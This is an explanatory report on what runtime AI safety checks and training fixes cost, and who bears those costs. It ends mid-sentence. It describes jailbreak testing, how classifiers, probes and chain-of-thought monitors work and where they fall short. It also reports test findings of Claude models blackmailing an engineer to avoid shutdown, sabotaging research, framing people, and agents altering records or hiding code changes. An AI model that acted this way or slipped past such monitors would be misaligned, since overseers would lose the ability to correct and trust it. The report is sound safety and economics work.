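# Who pays for runtime AI safety measures, and how that affects whether they are used

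## What runtime safety measures and training fixes are

A company that offers an AI model to the public can make it safer in two ways. A training fix changes the training data or the training process, which sets the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds), so that the model itself behaves better. For example, the company can train a chatbot to decline requests for help with chemical weapons. A runtime measure leaves the model unchanged and adds something that operates each time a person uses it, such as a filter that inspects every answer. Runtime measures are also called inference-time interventions, because running a finished model is known as inference.

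Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, uses both training fixes and runtime measures, and has tested how much the runtime measures add. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it generated 10,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, and tried them on a version of Claude that had been through such training. The model alone blocked 14% of them. Adding filters to its inputs and outputs raised the share above 95% and required 23.7% more computing. The model would not necessarily block so few in ordinary use, because Anthropic chose attacks that already worked well on current models, but the filters did catch most of the attacks that training had missed.

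### The path of a request

Suppose a security engineer pastes a program into a chatbot and asks for a working attack on a flaw in the program, to convince a sceptical manager that the flaw matters. The request is legitimate, but an attacker could send an identical one.

The model receives more text than the engineer typed, which can include the developer's standing instructions, earlier messages, files and search results. The developer wrote the standing instructions once, but the model has to process them with every query. According to Anthropic's user help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the safety checks run on every request and review everything the model reads, so text that the user never typed can trigger one.

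The next step is the input check, which is usually done by a classifier, a model that labels a prompt or an answer as acceptable or not, as a spam filter does with email. Much of the work of building a classifier happens long before the engineer sends a prompt. Anthropic's team writes a list of rules, called a constitution, that defines which content is allowed (recipes for mustard) and which is not (recipes for mustard gas). With Claude's help, it generates many artificial prompts and answers of both kinds, translates some into other languages, rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, and trains the classifier on the result. The trained classifier then runs on each new prompt, whether it is the engineer's question or a request for a birthday poem.

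If the prompt passes, the main model starts generating an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training fixes take effect here. Any tendency to refuse or to answer carefully is stored in the model's parameters, which do not change from one query to the next. The model would do this computing with or without the safety training, so a training fix adds no cost at this step unless it makes the answers longer.

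Generation also leaves a by-product. To produce each token the model computes a long list of intermediate numbers, its activations, and these carry information about what the text is about. A probe is a very small classifier that reads the activations the main model has already computed; one might, for instance, score each token of the engineer's answer for signs of attack code. In its simplest form, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set it out, the probe's estimate at token $t$ that the exchange is harmful is

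$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

Here $\psi_t$ is the list of activations, $W$ a list of weights, $b$ a constant, and $\sigma$ a function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. Training fixes $W$ and $b$ in advance, and the main model already computes $\psi_t$, so the probe only has to compute a weighted sum. During training, the researchers also average the scores over a sliding window of tokens so that one odd token does not get a whole answer flagged. A probe is still a runtime measure because it runs on every query, but it adds very little computation to each one.

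Chat services show answers as the model writes them, so a check on the finished answer would either come too late or delay showing it. The classifier that Cunningham and colleagues built therefore checks the prompt first, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as they appear. It evaluates each batch together with the prompt, because an answer can seem harmless by itself but harmful alongside the request that produced it.

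Running a capable classifier over every exchange is expensive, so the same team used a cascade, in which a cheaper classifier checks all traffic and passes only suspicious cases to a more expensive one. In their first version, about a tenth of traffic went on to the second check. A flag at the first stage leads only to a closer look, so the first classifier can be set to flag cases readily. Their final system uses a probe for the first stage. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on safety probes for Google's models, traces cascades to 2001 work on object detection, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected most of the negative cases and left the heavier computation for the doubtful ones.

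If no classifier flags the exchange, the engineer receives the answer as normal. If one does, it can stop the request before any output or partway through, according to *Refusals and fallback*, an Anthropic guide for software developers. The engineer then gets a refusal, or the system falls back by sending the blocked request to another, usually less capable, model. For example, a request to Claude Opus 5 for attack code may fall back to the older Opus 4.8. Attempts to extract a model's internal reasoning get no fallback.

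A fallback requires more computing because a second model runs the same request, sometimes continuing from text the first model had already produced. The second model has its own safety checks, which may block the request again. For about an hour afterwards, Anthropic tries to send later turns of the conversation straight to the fallback model, which avoids paying for an attempt that would predictably fail.

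The main model could also have refused the engineer's request because of its own training. This would look much like the classifier's block from outside. Anthropic labels both "refusal" in what it returns to software developers, with a further field identifying the classifier if there was one. But a trained refusal needs no extra machinery at runtime, unlike the block, which required a second model running beside the first.

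A developer can revise runtime measures after release without retraining the main model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it began with a very broad biology classifier and spent several weeks rewriting the rules to let harmless uses through. Anthropic said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months. The earlier release exposed users to false refusals, which are harmless requests that a safety measure blocks.

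### Costs, and who bears them

A fixed cost does not depend on how many queries the developer serves. For example, writing the rules for a classifier takes the same effort whether ten people use the model or ten million. A marginal cost is the cost of serving one more query, such as the chip time and electricity the classifier needs to read a prompt. The cost of a training fix is almost entirely fixed, though a developer may have to pay it again for each new model. Runtime measures also have a fixed cost, since somebody has to build the classifier, but each query adds to the total.

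Incidence refers to who ultimately bears a cost, regardless of who pays it first. A developer pays for the chips that run its filters, but if it then raises its prices, its customers bear some of the expense. How much they bear depends on the market. The burden can also be non-monetary, as when a safety measure leaves an engineer with a weaker model's answer.

An externality here means harm to people outside the sale. If a criminal uses code written by a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even though they had no part in the sale. Customers can pay for most product features they want, such as faster answers, but the patients have no say when the developer decides whether a safety filter is worth the money. Developers have their own reasons to care, including reputation and the risk of lawsuits. But they are still likely to buy less protection than the patients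 would want, and the shortfall is likely to be larger where protection is expensive.

### The alignment tax

People who work on AI safety have long worried about this, usually calling it the "alignment tax". An aligned system is, roughly, one that tries to do what its operators want, and the tax is the extra cost or lost performance of a safer system compared with a less safe one. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* entry traces the term to a talk the researcher Paul Christiano gave in August 2019 at EA Global, an effective altruism conference. Writers often date the talk to 2020, when a transcript appeared. Christiano credited the idea to the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and described the tax as the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

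In a talk whose slides he shared in *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Christiano separated two responses to the alignment tax. One is to pay it, by persuading developers and policymakers to care enough to accept it or by negotiating agreements under which everybody does. The other is to reduce it, through research that makes safe methods competitive with unsafe ones. The distinction also applies easily to runtime measures. A law requiring all developers to run output filters would get the tax paid, while replacing a costly classifier with a probe would reduce it.

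Christiano's notion of a tax was broad. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) was the first attempt to measure it, and it tested whether making a model better behaved lowers its performance on standard tests. The researchers wrote fourteen fictional conversations with a polite and accurate assistant, about 4,600 words in all, and placed them before every query. On programming tests, the smaller models did worse with this prompt, apparently because it confused them, while the two largest did somewhat better. On a language test called Lambada, models of every size did slightly worse. The researchers concluded that the tax is small for large models, but added that more intensive methods might well increase it.

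The same paper contains a second experiment that matters more here. A long prompt takes up space in the text a model can consider at once, and without special arrangements the model must process it again for every query. So Askell and colleagues trained the prompt into the model, a technique they named context distillation. They adjusted the parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$L(\theta) = D_{KL}\big(p_0(X \mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big)$$

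Here $p_0(X \mid C)$ represents the original model's predictions about a text $X$ given the prompt $C$, $p_\theta(X)$ represents the new model's predictions without the prompt, and $D_{KL}$ measures the gap between them. Once training has closed most of the gap, the new model behaves roughly as if it had read the fourteen conversations, and nobody has to supply them again. The prompted and distilled versions reduced toxic language by similar amounts. Human raters preferred the prompted version about 53% of the time, which the paper treats as weak evidence that distillation lost a little.

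The runtime measure and the training fix produce nearly the same behaviour. Both showed a similar small loss on Lambada, so a tax defined as lost performance is about the same for both. But calling both "the tax" hides the fact that whoever pays for the computing pays for a training fix once and for a runtime measure on every query. Suppose a training fix costs $2 million and a runtime measure costs a fifth of a cent per query. Over a billion queries, each costs $2 million. Over a hundred billion, the training fix still costs $2 million, but the runtime measure costs $200 million.

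In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, separates performance taxes from development taxes (researchers' time, computing for training, and payment for human feedback) and time-to-deployment taxes (the delay before a model is fit to release). Development taxes are mostly fixed costs. Leike proposed converting performance taxes into computing, so that if a safer model needs T% more computing at runtime to do as well as the less safe one, the tax is T%. This is close to what engineers call overhead, the extra computing a safety measure needs as a percentage of the computing needed without it.

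In one of Leike's examples, a model must produce four answers and keep the best, but only on 10% of tasks. The overhead is 30%, not the 40% tax Leike gives. The other 90% of tasks still need one answer each, so the total is 4 × 10% + 1 × 90% = 130% of the original computing.

Even Leike's scheme has no obvious category for a filter that leaves the main model unchanged and runs a second model on each query. One can convert the extra computation into a percentage and count it under performance, but that puts the developer's running costs in the same category as users' weaker answers, even though they fall on different people.

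Researchers care about the tax because they believe it affects whether developers adopt a technique. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) warned in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, that a technique with a high tax "might not see adoption". Leike suggested that in a competitive market even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive. Both argue from how markets work in general, and neither work measures what developers did when a safeguard's tax rose or fell.

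This report asks how much a runtime measure costs compared with a training fix that does the same job, who ends up bearing that cost (developers, their customers, or people who have never used the model), and whether this changes which measures developers adopt. Developers have published figures relevant to the first question, and their prices and billing rules offer some evidence on the second. No study has traced the cost through to its effect on adoption, so much of the answer to the third question rests on inference and on what happened in other industries.

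## What a runtime check costs per query

The computing cost of a check that runs on every query depends mainly on the size of the checking model. Having a second model of similar ability read everything could double the cost of a service, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Developers therefore check with smaller models and try to run even those on only part of their traffic.

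### The arithmetic of a cascade

In a cascade with two stages, the average cost of checking a query is

$$c = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first check, $c_2$ is the cost of the second, and $e$ is the share of traffic that the first check passes on. Every query incurs $c_1$, and a fraction $e$ of them incur $c_2$ as well.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) used this formula in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* to compare low-compute ways of screening prompts at Anthropic. They calculated $e$ from harmless prompts alone, assuming that harmful ones are a negligible part of real traffic. If that is right, $e$ is very nearly the first check's false-alarm rate, and almost all the second stage's computation is used on harmless prompts.

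Take the two-stage system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Its first classifier cost about a third as much to run as its second, and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier's cost is 1, then

$$c \approx 0.33 + 0.10 \times 1 = 0.43$$

The cascade costs 43% as much as running the larger classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for 0.33 of that 0.43, or about 77%, because it processes ten times as much as the second stage, though with a cheaper model.

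This limits what better targeting can save. If the first classifier passed 5% of traffic on instead of 10%, the total cost would fall by only 12%. Halving the cost of the first classifier would cut the total by 38%.

### How Anthropic's overhead fell

Anthropic's original system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, ran one classifier on prompts and another on answers, with an overhead of 23.7%. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* put the replacement's overhead at roughly 1%. If answering a query takes one cent of computing, a billion queries cost $10 million to answer. Checking them costs another $2.4 million at the old rate and $100,000 at the new one.

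The overhead did not fall steadily. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues compared four systems, setting the computing used by their own version of the original at 100. The third column below converts their figures into overheads, assuming that their version had the same 23.7% overhead as the original. The last column gives the rate at which testers trying to get past the checks found a serious weakness.

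| System | Computing used (original = 100) | Implied overhead | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 test queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100 | 23.7% | 0.019 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 36% | 0.009 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 6.6% | 0.009 |
| Probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.8% | 0.005 |

The first change was to use an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and answer together. The original system had used a fairly small model to watch answers, and the researchers now used a larger one, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, for the whole exchange. The checks needed 50% more computing, and the rate of serious weaknesses fell by about half.

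The cascade then cut computing by a factor of 5.4, but much of that saving came from switching to a newer model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and making the software that runs the classifiers more efficient. The researchers report that the updated second-stage classifier alone used a third as much computing as the old exchange classifier. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade itself, less than the 2.3 (1 divided by 0.43) that the formula gives. Rounding may explain part of the gap.

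The last step replaced the first classifier with a probe, which cut $c_1$ to almost zero and reduced the formula to $c \approx e\,c_2$. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the average cost was about 0.055, compared with 0.43 for the cascade. This matches the reported eightfold reduction. Most of the reduction came from the drop in $c_1$. If the probe had still sent 10% of traffic to the second stage, the cost would have fallen by a factor of 4.3.

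When the probe passes an exchange to the classifier, the system bases its final decision on both scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. The two tend to make different mistakes, so together they do better than either alone. On about 7,000 exchanges collected from testers, this combination outperformed running the classifier on every exchange, while using a hundredth of the computing. The reduction in computing is smaller on live traffic, about 18-fold at an escalation rate of 5.5%.

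The 5.5% figure is reliable because it comes from a month of real traffic. In December 2025, the researchers ran the system on conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in shadow mode, meaning that it scored them without acting on them. The 1% overhead needs more careful interpretation because Anthropic gives it for a different model, Claude Opus 4.0, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to the cost of a large model than to the cost of a small one.

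Nothing in the last column of the table suggests that the savings weakened protection. But the column is based on too few serious weaknesses to rank the later systems. The testers found 13 in the original system, then 2, 5 and 1 in its successors.

### What a probe saves, and what it costs to build

A probe is so cheap because it does very little arithmetic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers, each of which produces 4,096 activations for every token. A probe that reads all of them needs one multiplication and one addition for each, or

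$$2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, which is roughly 21,000 times as many.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had already tested how much accuracy this loses. They trained detectors of different sizes to spot prompts about biological weapons, focusing on prompts because they contain the vast majority of the tokens a service processes. Their largest separate classifier added about 25% to the main model's computation, and smaller ones added 9%, 2% and 0.6%. A probe added about 0.1% and performed better than the 2% classifier but worse than the 9% one. In an intermediate design, they retrained a copy of the main model's final layer and reused the main model's computation for the layers below it. This added about 4% and slightly outperformed the 25%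 classifier.

The figures for the probe and the retrained layer are illustrative, because the true ones depend on details of Claude that Anthropic keeps confidential. The researchers generated most of the harmful test prompts from a fixed set of questions and took the rest from people trying to defeat other classifiers. The study therefore could not show how well a probe would work against someone trying to defeat that probe. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat the 2026 system itself.

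Academic work on openly available models supports this. In *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations*, Meyoyan and Del Corro (2026) attached probes to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Their largest probe added 35 million parameters, about 1% of the model's size, while the separate guard models they compared it with have 7 or 8 billion, more than twice the size of the model itself. The probe scored 88.6 on one public safety test, compared with 88.9 for the best guard model. On another test, which used a kind of data the probe had not trained on, it scored 72.9 and the best guard model 70.8. A small company running a small model would therefore save proportionally more from a probe than Anthropic does, since a separate guard could cost more to run than the model itself.

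Google DeepMind tested its probes on a harder problem, telling requests for cyberattacks from ordinary security work. Its best probes made about as few errors as a check by Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind also tried a cascade. Unlike Anthropic's, it relies on the probe alone when the score is very low or very high, and sends only the cases in between to Flash.

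The paper reports that this cascade made fewer errors than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, and that its error rate was lowest when it consulted Flash on about 8% of prompts. These two results probably describe different settings. With a nearly free first stage, consulting Flash on 8% of prompts should cost about a twelfth as much as using it on all of them, while a fiftieth of the cost corresponds to consulting it on about 2%. The error bars are wide enough that the ranking of the methods is uncertain, and the researchers tested only prompts, not answers.

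The probes also took a lot of work to build. A simple probe that averaged its scores over the whole text missed 99% of the harmful prompts in a test with very long inputs. Training a probe on long inputs fixed this but made training 22 times as expensive. The team instead looked for designs that could learn from short prompts and still work on long ones, and the probe it chose missed 3%. To find it, the team trained each design from 100 random starting points and had an automated system generate and test about 2,500 more designs. Google accepted a higher fixed cost to get a marginal cost close to zero. That suits a company with Google's traffic better than one with a few thousand users, unless the smaller company can copy the published design.

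### OpenAI's 16%

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports a much larger figure, with safety reasoning taking up as much as 16% of total compute in some recent launches. In safety reasoning, a model reads a written policy and works out, step by step, whether a piece of content breaks it.

This is a share of the total, whereas overhead compares the safety measure with everything else. If a service uses 100 units of computing and 16 go on safety reasoning, the other 84 would have been needed anyway, so the overhead is

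$$\frac{16}{84} \approx 19\%$$

As a share of the total, the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's original system is about 19%. OpenAI's peak share was therefore slightly lower than the share Anthropic's original system used, and far higher than the share Anthropic's current system uses.

But these figures are only loosely comparable. OpenAI's 16% is the top of a range and comes from launches, when the company often starts with strict policies and heavy checking, then relaxes them as it learns more. It includes the reasoning model but apparently not the small classifiers that decide what that model should read. OpenAI also uses safety reasoning on images and on video from its Sora 2 model, while Anthropic's figures are for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google's ratio compares a probe with another way of checking, so it doesn't measure how much either adds to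 the cost of running Gemini.

One benefit of the extra computing is that OpenAI can change the rules by editing a document, because the reasoning model receives the policy as text each time it runs. An ordinary classifier learns a policy from thousands of labelled examples, and somebody has to retrain it whenever the policy changes. However, the reasoning model has to process the policy at every check. A developer can pay once to train the rules into a classifier or pay at every check for a model to process them, which is similar to the choice between context distillation and a long prompt.

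OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate than a reasoning model. It would make sense to use the reasoning model while the rules are changing every week, then train a classifier once they settle. The 16% would then apply mostly around launch. OpenAI limits the computing needed by using small classifiers to select what the reasoning model checks. It also runs some checks in the background so that users don't have to wait, though this doesn't reduce the computing.

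### The monitorability tax

The checks described so far mostly look for misuse by users. Developers also watch for misbehaviour by the model itself, such as cheating on a task. Much of the evidence for that is in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), monitors that read this reasoning did substantially better in almost every setting than monitors that had only the model's actions and answers.

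Some models are easier to monitor than others, and OpenAI measured this with 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In one type of test, researchers alter the model's task, for instance by adding a hint, and see whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning why the model's behaviour changed. In another, they list the possible ways to solve a problem and ask the monitor which one the model used.

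To see how model size affects monitorability, OpenAI trained a family of models in which the largest used about 100 times as much computing in pretraining (the first and longest phase of training) as the smallest. It then trained each one further on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and ran it at several levels of reasoning effort. A small model that reasons for longer can score as well on standard tests as a large model that reasons briefly, so OpenAI could compare the monitorability of models with equal scores.

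At equal ability, the smaller model reasoning for longer was generally easier to monitor than the larger one. This is probably because a large model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in its activations, which a monitor reading the text cannot see.

Each token a model writes takes computing. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that a small model needs a tenth as much computing per token as a large one but has to write 15 times as many tokens to reach the same score. Each answer then takes one and a half times as much computing. OpenAI calls the extra computing a monitorability tax. If the developer instead holds computing fixed, the small model is slightly less capable than the large one would have been, and OpenAI uses the same term for that loss.

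This tax has the opposite effect on costs from a training fix. If the developer trains only the smaller model, its fixed cost falls and its marginal cost rises. The overhead formula for filters doesn't count any of this tax, because there is no second model and the extra computing looks like ordinary use.

OpenAI notes that it trained each model only once and that the medium-sized one did not fit the trend well. It also notes that the ability tests were close to the training tasks and that it ignored the extra time users would have to wait. The finding that smaller models are easier to monitor at equal ability seems plausible, but the size of the tax could easily differ for other models and tasks.

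Written reasoning is still useful evidence, but it may now be a less complete guide to what a model is doing than it was when OpenAI ran its experiment. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some of them faster than the institute had expected. One change is that models can solve harder problems without writing anything down. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems this way that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

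Oversight will probably become more expensive if the chain of thought leaves more out. OpenAI found that giving a monitor more computing power improved its accuracy faster when it could see the chain of thought, so a less complete chain of thought should make the same computing power less effective. Monitors for agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are already expensive. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), developers typically have one frontier agent review the actions and reasoning of another, which comes much closer to doubling the bill than to adding 1%.

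### Saving costly checks for a few actions

A developer might be able to afford very expensive checks by using them rarely. Suppose that handling an action with every precaution, including review by several models, costs 100 times as much as handling it normally, and that only 0.1% of actions could do catastrophic damage. The total cost, compared with using no precautions, is

$$0.999 \times 1 + 0.001 \times 100 = 1.099$$

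which is an overhead of about 10%. On this view even an enormous safety cost is bearable if it falls on the right actions.

The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the developer already knows which actions are in the 0.1%. A first-stage check has to find them, and its false alarms are far more expensive than those in Anthropic's cascade. A detector that caught every dangerous action but wrongly flagged 1% of the others would send about 1.1% of all actions for the costly treatment, raising the overhead from 10% to about 109%. The developer could raise the threshold to flag fewer actions, but then some of the dangerous ones would get no special protection.

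Anthropic can tolerate a probe that sends 5.5% of traffic to a second check because that check uses fairly little computing. The overheads in the table imply that it takes roughly 15% as much as the answer it is checking. If the second check increased the computing for a query 100-fold, the same probe would push total computing to more than six times the original.

Adding screening stages can reduce the cost of expensive checks. Anthropic's probe and classifier together flag only about 0.05% of traffic, so giving those requests a check that costs 100 times as much as an ordinary query would add about 5% to the total cost. This works where inexpensive screening can narrow the traffic that far, as it seems to for weapons-related questions, where the danger usually shows in the text. It is harder to apply to agents, because a command to delete a database may look the same on a test machine,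 where it is harmless, as at a hospital, where it would be disastrous.

Counting actions can also understate how much computing the critical ones use, because important tasks, such as moving a large company's records to a new system, tend to be long. If the critical 0.1% of actions each need ten times the usual amount of computing, they account for about 1% of the total, and making them 100 times as expensive roughly doubles the bill.

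Developers could avoid the identification problem by routing all actions of a given kind, such as payments or changes to a live database, through one heavily checked agent and denying other agents permission to take them. Companies similarly give a few employees access to the bank account and make everyone else submit requests, rather than trying to guess who might misuse it. Permissions would then determine which actions get the expensive checks, with no classifier to raise false alarms. The 10% estimate becomes realistic if those actions are rare and short.

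OpenAI has tried a milder form of selective checking. After a model had answered, researchers asked it follow-up questions, such as whether it had done anything "sketchy", and had the monitor also read the reasoning behind its reply. This generally made the model easier to monitor, and a developer has to pay for the follow-up only when an answer already looks suspicious. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary.

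Neither approach does much about harm that builds up over many ordinary actions. An agent that slightly misreports its results in a thousand routine tasks may never touch a restricted system or trigger a second check. Catching this requires at least some check on all traffic, so the cost of the first stage still matters.

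## What a training fix costs, and when it is cheaper

Several teams have published enough detail to estimate how much computing their training fixes used. These fixes either remove dangerous text from the data a model learns from or train the model further in how to behave.

### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its knowledge from its pretraining text, some of which could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer can filter out that part before training so that the model never learns it.

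*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) did this with a cascade much like the ones that check live traffic. The first stage searched for 6,178 technical terms, which takes almost no computing. It let through about 92% of documents, and a small classifier checked the rest. The team then compared 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch on the filtered text with ones trained from scratch on the original.

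Training one model took about $3.14 \times 10^{22}$ arithmetic operations. Building and running the fullest version of the two-stage filter took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$, so the filter added

$$\frac{2.62 \times 10^{20}}{3.14 \times 10^{22}} \approx 0.83\%$$

Only about 30% of this extra computing went on scanning the training text. Most of the rest went on running existing Llama models to label documents and write examples for training the classifier. A developer that reused the finished filter on the same amount of text would need only the scanning, which adds about 0.25%. The percentage would be lower still for a larger model, because the computing needed for scanning depends on the amount of text, not the size of the model trained on it.

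But 0.83% probably understates the filter's cost, because it counts operations and chips do not always work at full speed. The filtering run occupied 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about a day and a half, or 2,880 chip-hours. On the reasonable assumption that each chip could train a model at 400 trillion operations a second, the whole training run took about 22,000 chip-hours, and filtering added about 13%. The team also started with 24,453 biology papers that other researchers had already identified as relevant to weapons. Those researchers spent more than $200,000 on their datasets and tests.

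The filter removed a good deal of the model's knowledge of weapons-related biology. On multiple-choice questions about the subject, where guessing would score 25%, the model trained on unfiltered text scored 43% and the filtered model 35%. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, which makes test-taking tricks harder, they scored 36% and 26%. The filtered model did slightly better on four general tests, averaging 57% against 56%.

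The knowledge was also hard to put back. The researchers trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. After 10,000 steps, the models still knew less than the unfiltered one, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred. However, an attacker could train for longer at little extra cost. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that good training text would be harder to get than computing power. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can run without the developer's runtime checks.

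Filtering did not help when the dangerous information was in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could easily answer with a particular scientific abstract to hand, and the filtered models did well when given the abstract. A second training fix called circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on chosen topics, largely prevented this, but it failed when the researchers combined fine-tuning with the abstracts. Filtering also doesn't seem to work well against rudeness. Other teams had removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which a model can pick up almost anywhere.

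Anthropic's filtering experiment had a smaller effect. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data, and the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because they measure how far each score is above the 25% expected from guessing. Scores on general tests did not fall significantly, although the mathematics results were noisy.

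The team faced the same trade-off between cost and accuracy that developers face at runtime. Its most accurate classifier on artificial test documents used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was too expensive to run over all the training data. A much smaller model was nearly as accurate, scoring 0.94 to Sonnet's 0.96 on a combined measure of misses and false alarms. Using Sonnet to double-check what the small model flagged unexpectedly made the filter useless, and the trained model scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than with no filtering. The researchers think the artificial documents were too unlike real ones. They could discover the problem only by pretraining models from scratch, which is slow and expensive.

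Filtering may work better on larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as the test subject. It reports that a model with 1.8 billion parameters trained on the filtered text would need about 7,000 times as much computing to become as good at medicine as one trained on unfiltered text. This factor was smaller for smaller models.

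### Training a model to behave better

Filtering mostly removes knowledge from a model. To change how the model acts, developers usually train it further after pretraining, which can take very little computing power.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes attempts to stop misbehaviour that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional scenarios, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged a rival's research or framed somebody for a crime. The table gives the average rate of such behaviour for Claude Sonnet 4 after training on different material.

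| Training material | Tokens | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 0 | 22% |
| Similar scenarios in which the AI behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the AI reasoning about its values | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

Three million tokens is very little compared with the 550 billion that O'Brien's small models learned from, which is about 180,000 times as many. Nearly all the cost of this fix therefore comes from working out what those 3 million tokens should be and producing them. For each example, Claude drafted a user's dilemma, revised it, wrote an answer, and then rewrote the answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why (a different document from the list of rules behind Anthropic's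 classifiers). When the researchers skipped the final rewrite, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%, hardly better than with no training. They had to make and test many datasets to learn this, and the token count of the best one doesn't reflect that work.

The advice data also did better on a separate, broader audit of the model's behaviour than training on scenarios that resembled the test, which reduced misbehaviour in the test without improving the audit results. Anthropic used such scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Opus 4.5. A developer that paid only for training on test-like scenarios would have had a good test result but a model that was not much safer.

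Another approach was to train models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, and the improvement lasted through later training. A model that still blackmails people in nearly a fifth of test scenarios would need other safeguards.

The research itself may soon cost less. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. Each attempt trained a model for about 30 minutes on one chip. The best methods reduced all ten problems, largely preserved general ability, and outperformed methods from 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. But the agents had public tests to aim at, and somebody still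 has to notice a new problem and work out how to measure it.

### Why "one-time" is only roughly right

A developer has to apply most training fixes again to each new model. Kutasov and colleagues have used their methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. Part of the cost does not recur, because the team can reuse its data and what it has learned. If $D$ is the cost of developing a fix, $R$ the cost of applying it to one model, and $k$ the number of models, then the total is

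$$F = D + kR$$

For O'Brien's filter, $D$ was about 70% of the extra computing and $R$ about 30%. The split would be different for another developer. $D$ also changes over time, because new models bring new problems, and each discovery can start another round of research. For example, after the work on blackmail, Anthropic found agents in simulated workplaces altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript.

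A training fix can also make every query more expensive by lengthening answers, or it can make answers less useful. The successful training examples in *Teaching Claude Why* contain more discussion of ethics than the unsuccessful ones, and a model that learned to discuss ethics more in every answer would need more computing. If the training made the average answer 1% longer, the extra computing would be close to what Anthropic's current classifiers use. The added expense could be especially large for models that reason at length before answering, because the developer pays for the reasoning too.

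Lost ability is harder to measure. The filtering studies found almost none on average, but their tests covered school biology, programming and general knowledge. Most users lose nothing, so the average can hide a large loss for a few, like a virologist whose legitimate question the model can no longer answer. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving trusted users access to a database of the missing material, since a filtered model can still use what it reads in a prompt. Anthropic has studied a method that confines sensitive knowledge to separate modules, which a developer could switch on only for some customers. Either approach would reduce the loss, but the developer would have to check who its users are.

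Runtime measures have fixed costs too. People spent 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, which comes to $340,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, on top of the cost of building the classifiers. Some of this work has to be repeated. A probe reads one model's activations, so a new model needs a new probe, although a separate classifier can be reused from one model to the next.

### The break-even point

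Let $F$ be the fixed cost of the training fix and $q$ the value it loses per query. Let $G$ be the fixed cost of the runtime measure and $c$ its cost per query, which should include the value lost to false refusals as well as the computing. Over $N$ queries, the training fix costs $F + qN$ and the runtime measure costs $G + cN$. The training fix is cheaper when

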